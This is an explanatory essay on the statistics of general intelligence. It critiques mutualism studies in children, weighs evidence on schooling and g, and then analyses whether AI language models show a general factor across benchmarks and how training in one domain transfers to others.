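The main objection to this study concerns β. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* (Sorjonen, Ingre and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a game of darts in which the maximum score is 30. A professional averages 26 and a beginner averages 16. If both score 15 in one round, the professional will probably score about 11 points more in the next, and the beginner about one point more. If both score 27, the beginner will probably drop by about 11 points and the professional by about one. Among players with the same score, being a professional therefore predicts a larger gain or a smaller drop, although nobody's skill has changed. This is an effect of regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual scores to be followed by scores closer to a person's average.

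Including the first reasoning score in the equation compares people who had the same first score. People with larger vocabularies tend to reason better, so those who scored no higher than the others were probably unlucky that day. They will improve more on the second test even if vocabulary has no effect on reasoning.

Sorjonen and colleagues simulated groups of 10,000 people whose abilities never changed and analysed their scores in this way. The analysis often found a coupling, even when the tests were highly reliable. They then reanalysed the real data without adjusting for the first score, and the coupling disappeared. The numbers are easy to reconcile. The two first scores correlated at 0.374, and β for reasoning was −0.602, so the overall association between vocabulary and the gain in reasoning is

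0.203 + 0.374 × (−0.602) = −0.022.

This alone doesn't show that the coupling was false. In the mutualism equation, an ability grows more slowly as it approaches its ceiling. People with large vocabularies tend to be good at reasoning already, so they have less room to improve, which could cancel a real benefit from vocabulary. An analysis that leaves out the first score would then miss a real coupling, although including that score can produce a false one. The dispute is over how much of the −0.602 comes from luck on the day and how much from people nearing their ceiling. Kievit and colleagues themselves said that β mixes the two, and two rounds of testing can't separate them.

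Sorjonen and colleagues also ran the analysis backwards in time. If vocabulary really speeds the growth of reasoning, the effect should turn negative, but it stayed positive. However, the backward effect was only 0.085 and not statistically significant, while in the simulations, where nothing changed, it was as large as the forward one. The real data therefore don't look like pure regression to the mean either, although this difference could be explained by reasoning scores being less spread out on the second test.

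Kievit and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. The closest thing to one is in a dispute about whether pupils' confidence in their own ability improves their marks. In *On Model Interpretability and Time-Reversal Testing in Analyses of Reciprocal Effects*, Núñez-Regueiro, Marsh and colleagues (2026) object that the simulated people had no growth to analyse, so the simulation shows little about data from people who do change. They add that leaving out the adjustment also biases the estimates. This is a fair limit on what the simulation shows, and Sorjonen and colleagues had already warned against applying it to cases with a real effect. But because the method finds coupling even among simulated people who haven't changed, its results alone can't establish that coupling exists.

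### Younger children

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) provides stronger evidence. In their first paper, Kievit and colleagues had predicted that couplings would be stronger in younger children, whose abilities grow faster, and that β would be weaker. The later study tested 227 children at about ages 6, 7 and 8, and both predictions held. The coupling from vocabulary to reasoning was 0.33 over the first year and 0.45 over the second. The coupling from reasoning to vocabulary was 0.22 over the first year and 0.28 over the second.

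Regression to the mean does not easily explain this. The false coupling it creates should shrink when β is weaker, yet the couplings grew. In the first year, β for reasoning was −0.27, so the overall association between vocabulary and the gain in reasoning was 0.33 − 0.27r, where r is the correlation between the two first scores. This is positive for any r, since r can't exceed 1. The researchers also fitted a straight line to each child's three scores. Children who started with larger vocabularies had steeper lines in reasoning, and children who started with better reasoning had steeper lines in vocabulary. This analysis did not adjust for the starting level of the ability that was growing, and Sorjonen and colleagues accept that it is less exposed to their criticism.

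Kievit, Hofman and Nation also tested whether their method is biased towards mutualism. They simulated 1,000 sets of scores in which a single g grew, slightly faster in children who had more of it, and the method correctly selected the g model in 999. A simple growing g is therefore an unlikely explanation of their results, but other common causes remain possible. For example, parents who read and talk to their children a lot might raise both their vocabulary at six and the rate at which their reasoning develops. Teachers might also give harder work to children with large vocabularies, in which case one ability would help another to grow, but through teaching rather than within the child's mind.

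Similar studies have had mixed results. *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022) found couplings of 0.13 to 0.28 in children aged 7 to 13, with and without a language disorder, using a test of copying patterns with blocks. Its method was similar to the 2017 study's and has the same weakness. *Longitudinal development of language and fine motor skills*, by Deserno, Fuhrmann and colleagues, found no coupling between language and hand control in young children, although children who improved less in one also improved less in the other. A common cause would produce this correlated growth without coupling. The result is not much of a problem for mutualism, because the theory only needs most couplings to be positive and hand control is hardly a typical mental ability.

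In *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025) analysed yearly tests of German pupils from the first to the fourth year of school. Cognitive ability predicted later mathematics achievement with small to moderate effects. Mathematics achievement predicted later cognitive ability more weakly, though the effect grew slightly over time. The researchers concluded that the influence runs mainly from cognitive ability to mathematics, because the effects in the other direction fell below 0.20, their threshold for practical relevance.

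That threshold would also rule out one of the two couplings in the 2017 study. The model with effects in both directions fitted significantly better than the one-way model, and mutualism doesn't require couplings to be equal, so the result is evidence more of asymmetry than of one-way influence. The evidence is also not very secure, because only 366 of the original 1,726 pupils had complete data. The ability test included arithmetic, so some of the link between the two scores may come from shared content, which would be consistent with sampling theory.

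A dispute over data from 160 Chinese schoolchildren shows most clearly how little such data can settle. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the children three times and concluded that associative learning (forming connections between pieces of information) and fluid intelligence reinforce each other. In *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) fitted five models to simulated data with the same correlations, because they could not get the original scores. Simulated scores work as well as real ones here because these models depend only on the correlations.

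The type of model that Ren and colleagues had used showed a positive effect of associative learning on later fluid intelligence, at 0.29, but no significant effect in the other direction. In two time-reversed models, high ability instead seemed to hold back growth. A fourth model found no effects, and a fifth, which allowed the two abilities no influence on each other, fitted just as acceptably. The critique therefore removes this study from the evidence for mutualism, but the data aren't evidence against mutualism either, because models with and without this influence both fit.

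### What g says about who will improve

Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structure and Change*, approached the problem from the side of g. They asked whether the factor that describes differences between children also describes how children change, and used four studies:

| Study | Children actually tested | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 425, aged about 4 to 17 | Twice, a year apart |
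| 2 | 268, aged about 4 to 11 | Twice, a year apart |
| 3 | 313, aged about 6 to 11 at the start | Three times, a year apart |
| 4 | 155, aged about 5 to 7 | 30 training sessions, with wider tests at sessions 1, 15 and 30 |

For the first two studies, they also used a computer model to generate eight more years of scores, and added 875 simulated children to one study and 532 to the other. The simulated results show what the model implies rather than how children develop. All the figures here come from real children.

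In every study, g described the differences between children well, accounting for 35 to 67 per cent of the variance. Children also mostly kept their positions relative to one another. In Study 1, their g scores correlated at 0.89 from one year to the next. But g barely predicted which children would improve more than expected for their age and starting scores. Its correlations with that improvement were 0.12, 0.05 and 0.07 in the first three studies.

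Improvement also had only a weak general factor. In Study 3, gains in attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning were practically uncorrelated with one another in both years. Children who gained more than their classmates in the first year were no more likely to do so in the second. The main exception was Study 2, where one factor accounted for 41 per cent of the variance in gains.

These results fit poorly with the idea that children gain g at different rates, since a child who improves more than others in one ability should then tend to improve more in the rest. They fit better with the idea that every child's g rises at about the same pace. Differences in gains would then come mostly from the parts specific to each ability, which needn't correlate.

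Study 3 doesn't support mutualism either. It tested 24 possible links between one ability and later gains in another, and none was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The children were about the age at which Kievit, Hofman and Nation had found the strongest couplings between abilities, though Study 3 didn't test vocabulary. The best predictor of a child's score in an ability was the child's previous score in that ability.

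Measurement error weakens all these conclusions, because a gain is the difference between two imperfect scores. If a test has a reliability of 0.90 and its scores correlate at 0.85 from year to year, the gains have a reliability of only 0.33. Two gains measured this unreliably would show a correlation of about 0.17 even if their true correlation were 0.5. Demetriou and colleagues report that some of their measures of change were very unreliable. Studies that found weak correlations between gains could therefore easily have missed a modest link.

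Studies of ageing have found something closer to a general factor of change. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* (2014) reports that one broad dimension accounted for a sizable part of the variation in how older people's abilities changed, and cites strong evidence for a similar factor in early childhood. It doesn't infer a single cause. Many causes could produce the same pattern if they tend to occur together or if each affects many abilities. This explanation is close to Thomson's view.

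### Training attention

In all these studies, researchers measured how abilities changed without trying to change them. In Study 4, however, Demetriou and colleagues gave children about 30 practice sessions, roughly one every two weeks, on three tasks requiring attention. In one task, the children saw pictures of two objects and had to choose the one that is bigger in real life, even when the picture showed it smaller. The researchers then looked for far transfer, or improvement on tasks unlike those practiced.

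Children who progressed more in attention didn't reliably progress more in untrained abilities. Across 64 statistical models linking the two, no effect remained significant after correction. Process overlap theory predicts wide benefits from strengthening attention control, since most tests need it. But the children may have become better at the three tasks without gaining much attention control, in which case the theory would predict little transfer. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show how much the training improved any ability.

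A lack of far transfer is compatible with all three theories, each for a different reason. Training may improve only the ability specific to the trained task, leave the resource limits unchanged, or strengthen processes that other tests don't use. But a lack of far transfer does rule out the more optimistic versions of each theory, in which practising any demanding task makes people more intelligent.

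### Does schooling raise g?

School is a far larger intervention than any course of attention training, and it does raise IQ scores. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* cites a meta-analysis of 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people, in which an additional year of education raised scores by about one to five points. Its own analysis, which used genetic differences between people to estimate cause and effect, suggests that education raises intelligence and that intelligence also leads people to stay in education.

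The size of the gain depends on the stage of schooling and on how researchers measured it. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (2024) gives the breakdown from a meta-analysis:

| Additional year | Estimated gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Starting school a year earlier | 5.23 |
| Staying in basic education a year longer | 2.06 |
| A year of higher education | 1.20 |

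The first estimate is among the more trustworthy because it relies on the cut-off date for starting school. Children born a few weeks apart on either side of that date are almost the same age but can differ by a year of schooling. The estimate for higher education is more doubtful. Researchers compare people who had similar scores before some of them went to university, which brings back the problem with the darts. If two people have the same score at 18, the one who goes on to university may well be more able but have had a bad day when tested. In the 2024 paper, the effect of higher education shrinks once the analysis accounts for unreliable tests.

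A higher IQ score may reflect gains on only some subtests rather than a higher g. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, measured several abilities separately in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11, using the cut-off date for school entry to isolate the effect of schooling. Schooling improved working memory, reasoning and acquired knowledge, with standardized effects of around 0.15. A rise in g would produce gains this broad, but so could practice in the many separate skills that children use at school.

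Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They had intelligence scores for 1,091 people at age 11 and their results on ten varied tests at age 70. Education's benefit to each test was not proportional to the test's g loading, as it would have been if education worked only by raising g. In the best-fitting model, education improved particular skills directly, with no effect through g.

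This study also adjusts for an earlier score, so the darts problem could apply. People who stayed at school longer may have been more able at 11 than their scores suggested. But that error would tend to create a false effect of education on g. Ritchie and colleagues found no effect on g, which makes their conclusion more credible. They studied education after age 11 and measured its effects almost sixty years later, so their results don't show whether the first years of school raise g in children.

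The result means that g, if it exists, is hard to raise by teaching. It doesn't refute g as a cause. Spearman wrote in 1927 that education strongly affects differences in specific abilities but normally has little effect on g. The result is also unsurprising under sampling theory, because lessons can strengthen some processes without affecting others.

*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* (2020) argues that mutualism can also explain this. If g is only a result of abilities influencing one another, education cannot act on g directly. It can improve only narrow abilities, which may then improve others.

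That last step is a problem if the couplings are strong. In the earlier example of sixteen abilities with couplings of 0.05, if schooling raised the resource limits of four abilities by 1 each, those four would eventually gain 1.71 each and the twelve untaught abilities would gain 0.76 each. Gains that widespread should have appeared at least partly as a rise in g. Ritchie and colleagues found no such effect, which suggests that couplings are weak after the age of 11 or link only a few abilities. Kievit's results are consistent with this, since the couplings were smaller in adolescents than in young children.

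## Do AI models share a general factor?

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the correlations are stronger than those between people's scores on mental tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) compared 591 models from a public leaderboard on twelve tests of mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Every correlation was positive, and the average was 0.73, whereas human tests usually correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. One general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people.

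Better measurement explains part of this difference. Models don't get tired, so their tests can contain thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance on their scores. The six shortest tests correlated at only 0.63 on average. The tests were also rather alike. Nine of the twelve came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and none measured spatial ability.

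Ilić and Gignac expected four group factors under the general one, matching the human abilities of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. That statistical model didn't give a usable solution, so they settled on a single group factor that combined reading and knowledge. They also left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement. An intelligence test is supposed to contain unfamiliar problems, but an AI model's training text may have included very similar questions.

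*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) studied newer models and found an even stronger factor. It accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper presents this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a weakness of current benchmarks, because many of them seem to measure the same thing. Such overlap weakens the evidence for a general capability, since near-duplicate tests would produce a strong factor whatever the models were like.

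The number of factors also depends on the method. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight and found that model size made little difference to most of them. It used varimax rotation, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and ties each one, as far as possible, to only a few tests. This tends to divide a general factor among the others, so finding eight factors is not evidence against a general one.

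### Did the factor weaken when reasoning models arrived?

Krakauer looked for changes in the factor over time, using 39 models and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models that had scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA, GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, which implies an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.88.

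Much of this comes from general progress, because later models tend to be better at everything. Release date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. To remove its effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, so the factor isn't only a product of release dates. But removing the time trend does not remove differences between models released at the same time. A company may release a large model and a small, cheap one in the same month, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

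Krakauer then divided the models into four periods and analysed each separately, without GPQA:

| Period | Main development | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | Growth in size and data | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | Very large models | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | More competition and new designs | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

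Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while every company was building larger versions of the same kind of model, and fell when companies began to specialize.

The figures for the first and last periods provide almost no evidence of this, because with so few models the first component is large even if scores on the benchmarks are unrelated. With unrelated scores on four benchmarks, it would explain about 60 per cent of the variance on average for four models and about 72 per cent for three. The reported 64 and 79 per cent are close to these values. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period has too few models for a statistical test.

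The evidence for a second dimension in that period also contains an error. The variances of the four components must add up to 4, and the first accounts for 2.56 (64 per cent), which leaves 1.44 for the other three. But Krakauer gives the second component a variance of 1.88. On the scaling that the paper's appendix uses for the other periods, the figure would be about 1.41. In every group of models large enough to test, the second component was no larger than expected by chance.

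The remaining evidence is the drop between the two middle periods, from 92 to 80 per cent on four benchmarks and from 92 to 77 per cent on five. These figures come from seven or eight models per period. In a sample of seven, an observed correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.95.

Even if the fall is real, specialization may not be the cause. Correlations also shrink when the models in a group are closer together in ability, because specific strengths then account for more of the differences between them. If the spread of general capability fell by a little under half and nothing else changed, the first component's share on five benchmarks would fall from 92 to 77 per cent. This could easily have happened, because the average score rose from 59 to 80 per cent between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. The earlier period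 lasted about a year, twice as long as the later one. This weakens Krakauer's argument that release dates can't explain the fall because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another.

Krakauer attaches most importance to a change in the direction of the first component, meaning a change in how much weight it gives each benchmark. When DeepSeek V3 joined the five-benchmark sample, the direction shifted by 6.4 degrees, far more than it ever did on four benchmarks. But the weights before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means identical, so what counted as general capability hardly changed.

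### Does removing the factor reveal specialization?

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain one ability at the expense of another.

Arithmetic alone gives almost exactly this average. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component (0.44 to 0.46), so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average across the five standardized scores. The remainders must add up to about zero for every model, so a model above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others.

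Suppose each of the five remainders has variance v, and the average covariance between pairs is c. Their sum has variance 5v + 20c, because each of the ten pairs counts twice. But the remainders always sum to zero, so this variance is zero and c = −v/4. The average correlation is therefore −0.25, whether or not the models specialize. For k equally weighted benchmarks, it is −1/(k − 1).

The same problem affects a test of whether these trade-offs are permanent. Krakauer compared the two middle periods and found that four of the six correlations between benchmarks kept the same sign, all of them negative. The paper treats this as evidence of a genuine feature of the models, but with four benchmarks the average correlation has to be about −0.33, so most pairs are likely to be negative in both periods anyway.

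Individual pairs could still be informative if their correlations differ a lot from the average. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA correlated at +0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA at −0.80. Krakauer interprets the first pair as reasoning and the second as carrying out procedures.

However, GSM8K and HumanEval were also the easier pair for most of these models, and differences in difficulty can produce the same pattern. Take three models whose capability rises in equal steps:

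| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 2% |
| Middling | 80% | 20% |
| High | 98% | 80% |

These scores follow the S-shaped curve from earlier, and a single number determines all of them. The middling model scores nearly as high as the best one on the easy benchmark but close to the worst on the hard one. Yet after the subtraction, it looks like a specialist in easy tests, and the other two look like specialists in hard ones. Two easy benchmarks would then correlate positively with each other and negatively with hard ones. Krakauer used the raw percentages, so the two clusters may reflect differences in difficulty rather than different abilities.

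### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The research organization Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. It uses the equation of Ho and colleagues, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and a slope.

No model has been tested on every benchmark, so an ordinary average would depend on which ones each model was tested on. The index solves this by estimating all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Suppose one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark and another only on a hard one. The scores of other models tested on both show how much harder the second benchmark is, so the index can place the two models on the same scale.

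The slope is how sharply a benchmark separates models near its level of difficulty. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The index's scale is arbitrary; Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

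The equation assumes that each model has a single capability, so it would produce an index even if models had several unrelated ones. Evidence for or against a general factor has to come from how well the index predicts individual scores. It predicts them well overall, but its errors tend to be similar for models from the same developer.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions with a principal component analysis of the same data. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight but accounted for only about half of the variance, compared with Krakauer's 90 per cent. One likely reason is that the benchmarks were more varied and included games, video and computer use. The analysis also had to fill in missing scores using those of the five most similar models, which may have made the models look more consistent than they are.

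The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they were good at long computer tasks and lower if they were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and suggested that it reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on programming. This is better evidence of specialization than the negative correlations are, because it matches something known about the developer. It is still weak, because a pattern of borderline significance may not appear in new data.

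Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does better on mathematics benchmarks than its general score would suggest. But these indices can't show whether one field is advancing faster than another in the long run. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales each index to rise at the same pace as the general one. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to measure that field. A high general score is therefore only indirect evidence of cybersecurity skill.

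### Correlations without a common ability

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers improve all of them because customers want models that can do everything.

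The contingent explanation can account for a strong general factor, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose companies release models at a steady rate for four years, while separate teams raise the score on each benchmark by 15 points a year. Progress alone gives the scores on each benchmark a variance of 60²/12 = 300. Suppose also that each score varies randomly around the trend with a standard deviation of 7 points, which adds a variance of 49. Scores on any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 300/349 = 0.86. With five benchmarks, the first component accounts for 89 per cent of the variance, even though work on one benchmark never helps with another.

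In this example, removing the time trend would remove the correlations. In Krakauer's data they fell only to 0.71, so steady progress can't fully explain them. But companies also differ in money, staff and computing power. If the richest company spends more on every subject than its rivals, its models will score above the trend on every benchmark, even if no common ability underlies the scores.

Model size is another possible cause of the positive manifold. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks, mostly reasoning and language, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. After he subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, the average fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the positive manifold, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the full positive manifold in people.

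Kearns regards the general factor as largely a stand-in for model size. In his data, a standard factor model produced one dominant factor with 72 per cent of the variance that the tasks shared. His preferred model, which includes size, instead produced two large factors with 41 and 36 per cent. But a version that left size out and only corrected the scores for the S-shaped curve gave nearly the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so it was the correction, not the inclusion of size, that broke up the dominant factor. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Size is also an incomplete measure of training, because a small model trained on a lot of good text can beat a larger one trained on less.

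Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and Krakauer suggests that this could produce the correlations. Shared text can't produce them by itself, because correlations depend on differences between models. It could if some models saw more of the text or learned it better, since web text covers every subject.

Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered copies of others. Copies score roughly the same as their originals across the tests, so a sample of thousands may contain far fewer independent cases. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 per cent of their 3,862 models for reasons like this, and the results hardly changed. However, they judged similarity partly by the models' names, so they may have missed some related models.

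Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between model rankings on benchmarks of the same type, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between those of different types. The small gap suggests that most of what the benchmarks share is not specific to a subject. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of models will correlate strongly, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test.

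Developers can also train their models for the best-known benchmarks. One way to check is to test models on something developers are unlikely to have prepared for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret. This counts against the most extreme contingent explanation, in which developers have to work for every gain separately. But this is only one game, and the article still leaves the cause of the correlations open.

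### What the three theories make of the factor

A strong general factor fits the latent-factor account most easily. But models differ widely in compute and company resources, which can raise every score by improving each skill separately, as a longer school day can. A strong factor is therefore weaker evidence for a single general ability in AI models than in people, who differ less in how much teaching they get. A weakening factor would not refute the account either, because the models may have become more alike in general ability, or reasoning training may have added a group factor for mathematics and science.

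Mutualism can also produce correlations this strong. In the example with sixteen abilities, a correlation of 0.73 requires a coupling of about 0.056, compared with 0.05 for a correlation of 0.51. If extra compute raised the limits of all the abilities together, weaker couplings would be enough. The theory predicts that the factor should change in strength as abilities develop over the stages of learning. Krakauer's periods contain different finished models, so a change between them doesn't test this prediction.

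In Thomson's version of sampling, benchmarks that correlate at 0.73 would each use about 73 per cent of a common pool of processes. Such a large share is more plausible for language models than for school subjects, because every benchmark requires a model to read a question, follow instructions and produce an answer in the right form.

Process overlap theory more definitely predicts that benchmarks will correlate less closely once these shared processes are no longer a bottleneck, because specific skills will then matter more. In Krakauer's data, the correlations weakened as average scores rose from 59 to 80 per cent. This fits the prediction, but the correlations would also weaken if the higher-scoring models varied less in general ability. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare a weak group of models with a strong group that varies just as much in general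 ability, using benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for either group.

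## What improves when a model is trained in one domain

Correlations between finished models don't show whether one ability helps another. In February 2026 Yang and colleagues tested this more directly by training a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base in each of four domains and testing every copy in all four. The science problems were all multiple-choice. In every logic problem, some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. There were 36 kinds of puzzles.

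In the resulting transfer matrix, each column is a test, and each number is the gain in percentage points from the first training step to the last.

| Trained in | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training in any one domain raised scores in all of them. Mathematics scores rose 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on, and logic problems raised them almost as much as mathematics problems did. Logic scores rose 77 points when the model trained on logic problems, but only 4 to 13 points when it trained on other domains.

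So training in other domains readily improved performance in mathematics, but training in mathematics did comparatively little for other domains. Training on puzzles improved performance in both science and logic more than training in mathematics did. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern across six domains in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. Training on questions about tables raised accuracy in simulation (working out what a program does without running it) by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training in mathematics raised it by 5.0. Mathematics was among the least useful of the six sources, although developers use it more than any other domain for this kind of training.

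### Do the gains follow a single factor?

If training changes other abilities only by raising one shared factor, the gains should pass the tetrad test. For models trained on science or puzzles and tested on mathematics and logic, this means that the gain in mathematics from science times the gain in logic from puzzles should equal the product of the other two gains. The first product is 20.8 × 12.76 = 265, and the second is 18.2 × 3.63 = 66.

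Training on puzzles improved mathematics slightly less than training on science did, so it should also have improved logic slightly less, by about 3.2 points compared with 3.6 for science. Instead, it improved logic by 12.8 points. The gap between the expected and actual gains is about three times the typical error from the choice of questions on the 700-question logic test.

This is the most lopsided of the six possible comparisons, and it would be unfair to judge the theory on it alone, so the table below gives all six. The four copies of the model were identical at the start, so differences between their starting scores are noise. The last column reduces this noise by measuring every gain from the average starting score.

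| Sources | Targets | Products, from each run's own start | Products, from the average start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, puzzles | Mathematics, logic | 265 and 66 | 267 and 88 |
| Logic, puzzles | Mathematics, science | 449 and 244 | 405 and 219 |
| Mathematics, puzzles | Science, logic | 114 and 167 | 115 and 177 |
| Science, logic | Mathematics, puzzles | 71 and 56 | 92 and 35 |
| Mathematics, logic | Science, puzzles | 30 and 51 | 40 and 43 |
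| Mathematics, science | Logic, puzzles | 21 and 14 | 15 and 17 |

The comparisons with puzzles as a source are unequal either way. Those with puzzles as a target provide little evidence because they depend on gains of only 2 to 4 points and change a lot with the starting scores. Percentage points are also an uneven scale, but the ratio of 265 to 66 is still nearly four to one after the scores are converted with the S-shaped curve.

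A defender of g could add a group factor for logic and puzzles, which are plainly related. That would explain why training on puzzles improved logic more than training on science did. But it would make the comparison between mathematics and puzzles harder to explain, because training on puzzles helped science a surprising amount. For this model, the evidence against a single factor is fairly good, though each row of the matrix comes from one training run, and a second run might give noticeably different gains.

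### Training in a second domain

Yang and colleagues also trained models in two domains, one after the other, and compared them with models trained in only one. The scores from this experiment can't be combined with those in the transfer matrix. Models trained only in mathematics have a final score of 66.3 per cent in the matrix and 82.8 per cent in this experiment. For models trained only in logic, the final scores are 97.7 per cent in the matrix and 88.1 per cent in this experiment. These differences are probably due to different testing conditions.

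In each table cell, the first number is the change when the model trained in the other domain afterwards, and the second is the change when it trained in the other domain beforehand.

| Domain tested (score after training in it alone) | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (82.8) | – | +0.5 / −5.0 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −4.0 / −3.1 |
| Science (38.3) | −12.9 / +2.5 | – | −0.8 / −0.2 | −0.8 / +0.7 |
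| Logic (88.1) | −2.1 / −0.3 | −5.1 / −7.6 | – | 0.0 / −1.1 |
| Puzzles (20.2) | −0.5 / −1.7 | −1.1 / +1.7 | +0.3 / +0.1 | – |

When the researchers started from the base model, training in each domain improved every other domain. Here only 7 of the 24 changes are gains, and the largest is 2.5 points. Training in mathematics seems to have already provided whatever benefit logic training gives to mathematics. One would expect this if most of the transfer in the matrix came from removing one shared weakness, since training in any of the four domains could remove it and it needs removing only once.

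The largest loss is the 12.9-point fall in science when mathematics training followed science training. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the same pattern appeared when Yang and colleagues trained models on twelve sequences of three domains, all including mathematics and science. Final science scores were 35.9 to 39.4 per cent when mathematics came before science, and 26.3 to 32.4 per cent when science came first. Final mathematics scores were also higher when mathematics came before science, at 80.5 to 84.0 per cent compared with 77.0 to 79.7 per cent.

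The cause is unclear. The science problems and GPQA are both multiple-choice, so later training in mathematics may have weakened the model's habit of choosing an option more than any knowledge of science. The final score of 25.4 per cent is about what guessing would produce. But this explanation doesn't show why science training should make mathematics harder to learn afterwards.

Forgetting is only part of the explanation. A model trained on science, then mathematics, then logic reached only 63.8 per cent in logic, even though logic came last. Earlier training had somehow made logic harder to learn. When the researchers mixed the three domains instead, logic reached 95.4 per cent, better than with logic alone, and science rose slightly to 40.0 per cent. Evidently, two domains can interfere with each other when trained in sequence and still be compatible. In a mixture, training on one domain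 can quickly correct any damage done by another.

### Why mathematics appears to hurt programming

Training in one domain can raise a model's scores on some tests and lower them on others. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on either ordinary mathematics problems or CountDown, a mathematical game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on ordinary problems raised the base model's average score on puzzles from 9 per cent to 24 per cent, and training on CountDown raised it to 21 per cent. The average score in programming fell from 67 per cent to 61 and 30 per cent respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that mathematical skills help with puzzles but hinder coding.

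The separate programming scores make it doubtful that the model became worse at programming. Training on the ordinary mathematics problems raised its score on HumanEval from 70 to 82 per cent but cut its score on MBPP, another test of short programs, from 65 to 39. MBPP began with three worked examples and HumanEval with none, so the model may instead have become worse at following the examples' format. Training on both kinds of mathematics together left the programming average at 64 per cent, close to where it started.

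The gain on puzzles may also come partly from learning the answer format. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver matches people to houses, pets and so on from a list of clues, the base model scored 0.3 per cent. A version already fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 31.5 per cent before any reinforcement learning. Training in either kind of mathematics raised the base model's score to about 21 per cent, and training in programming raised it to 31 per cent. All three kinds of training gave the model practice in answering in the required form, which is a more likely explanation than each one separately teaching it to solve zebra puzzles.

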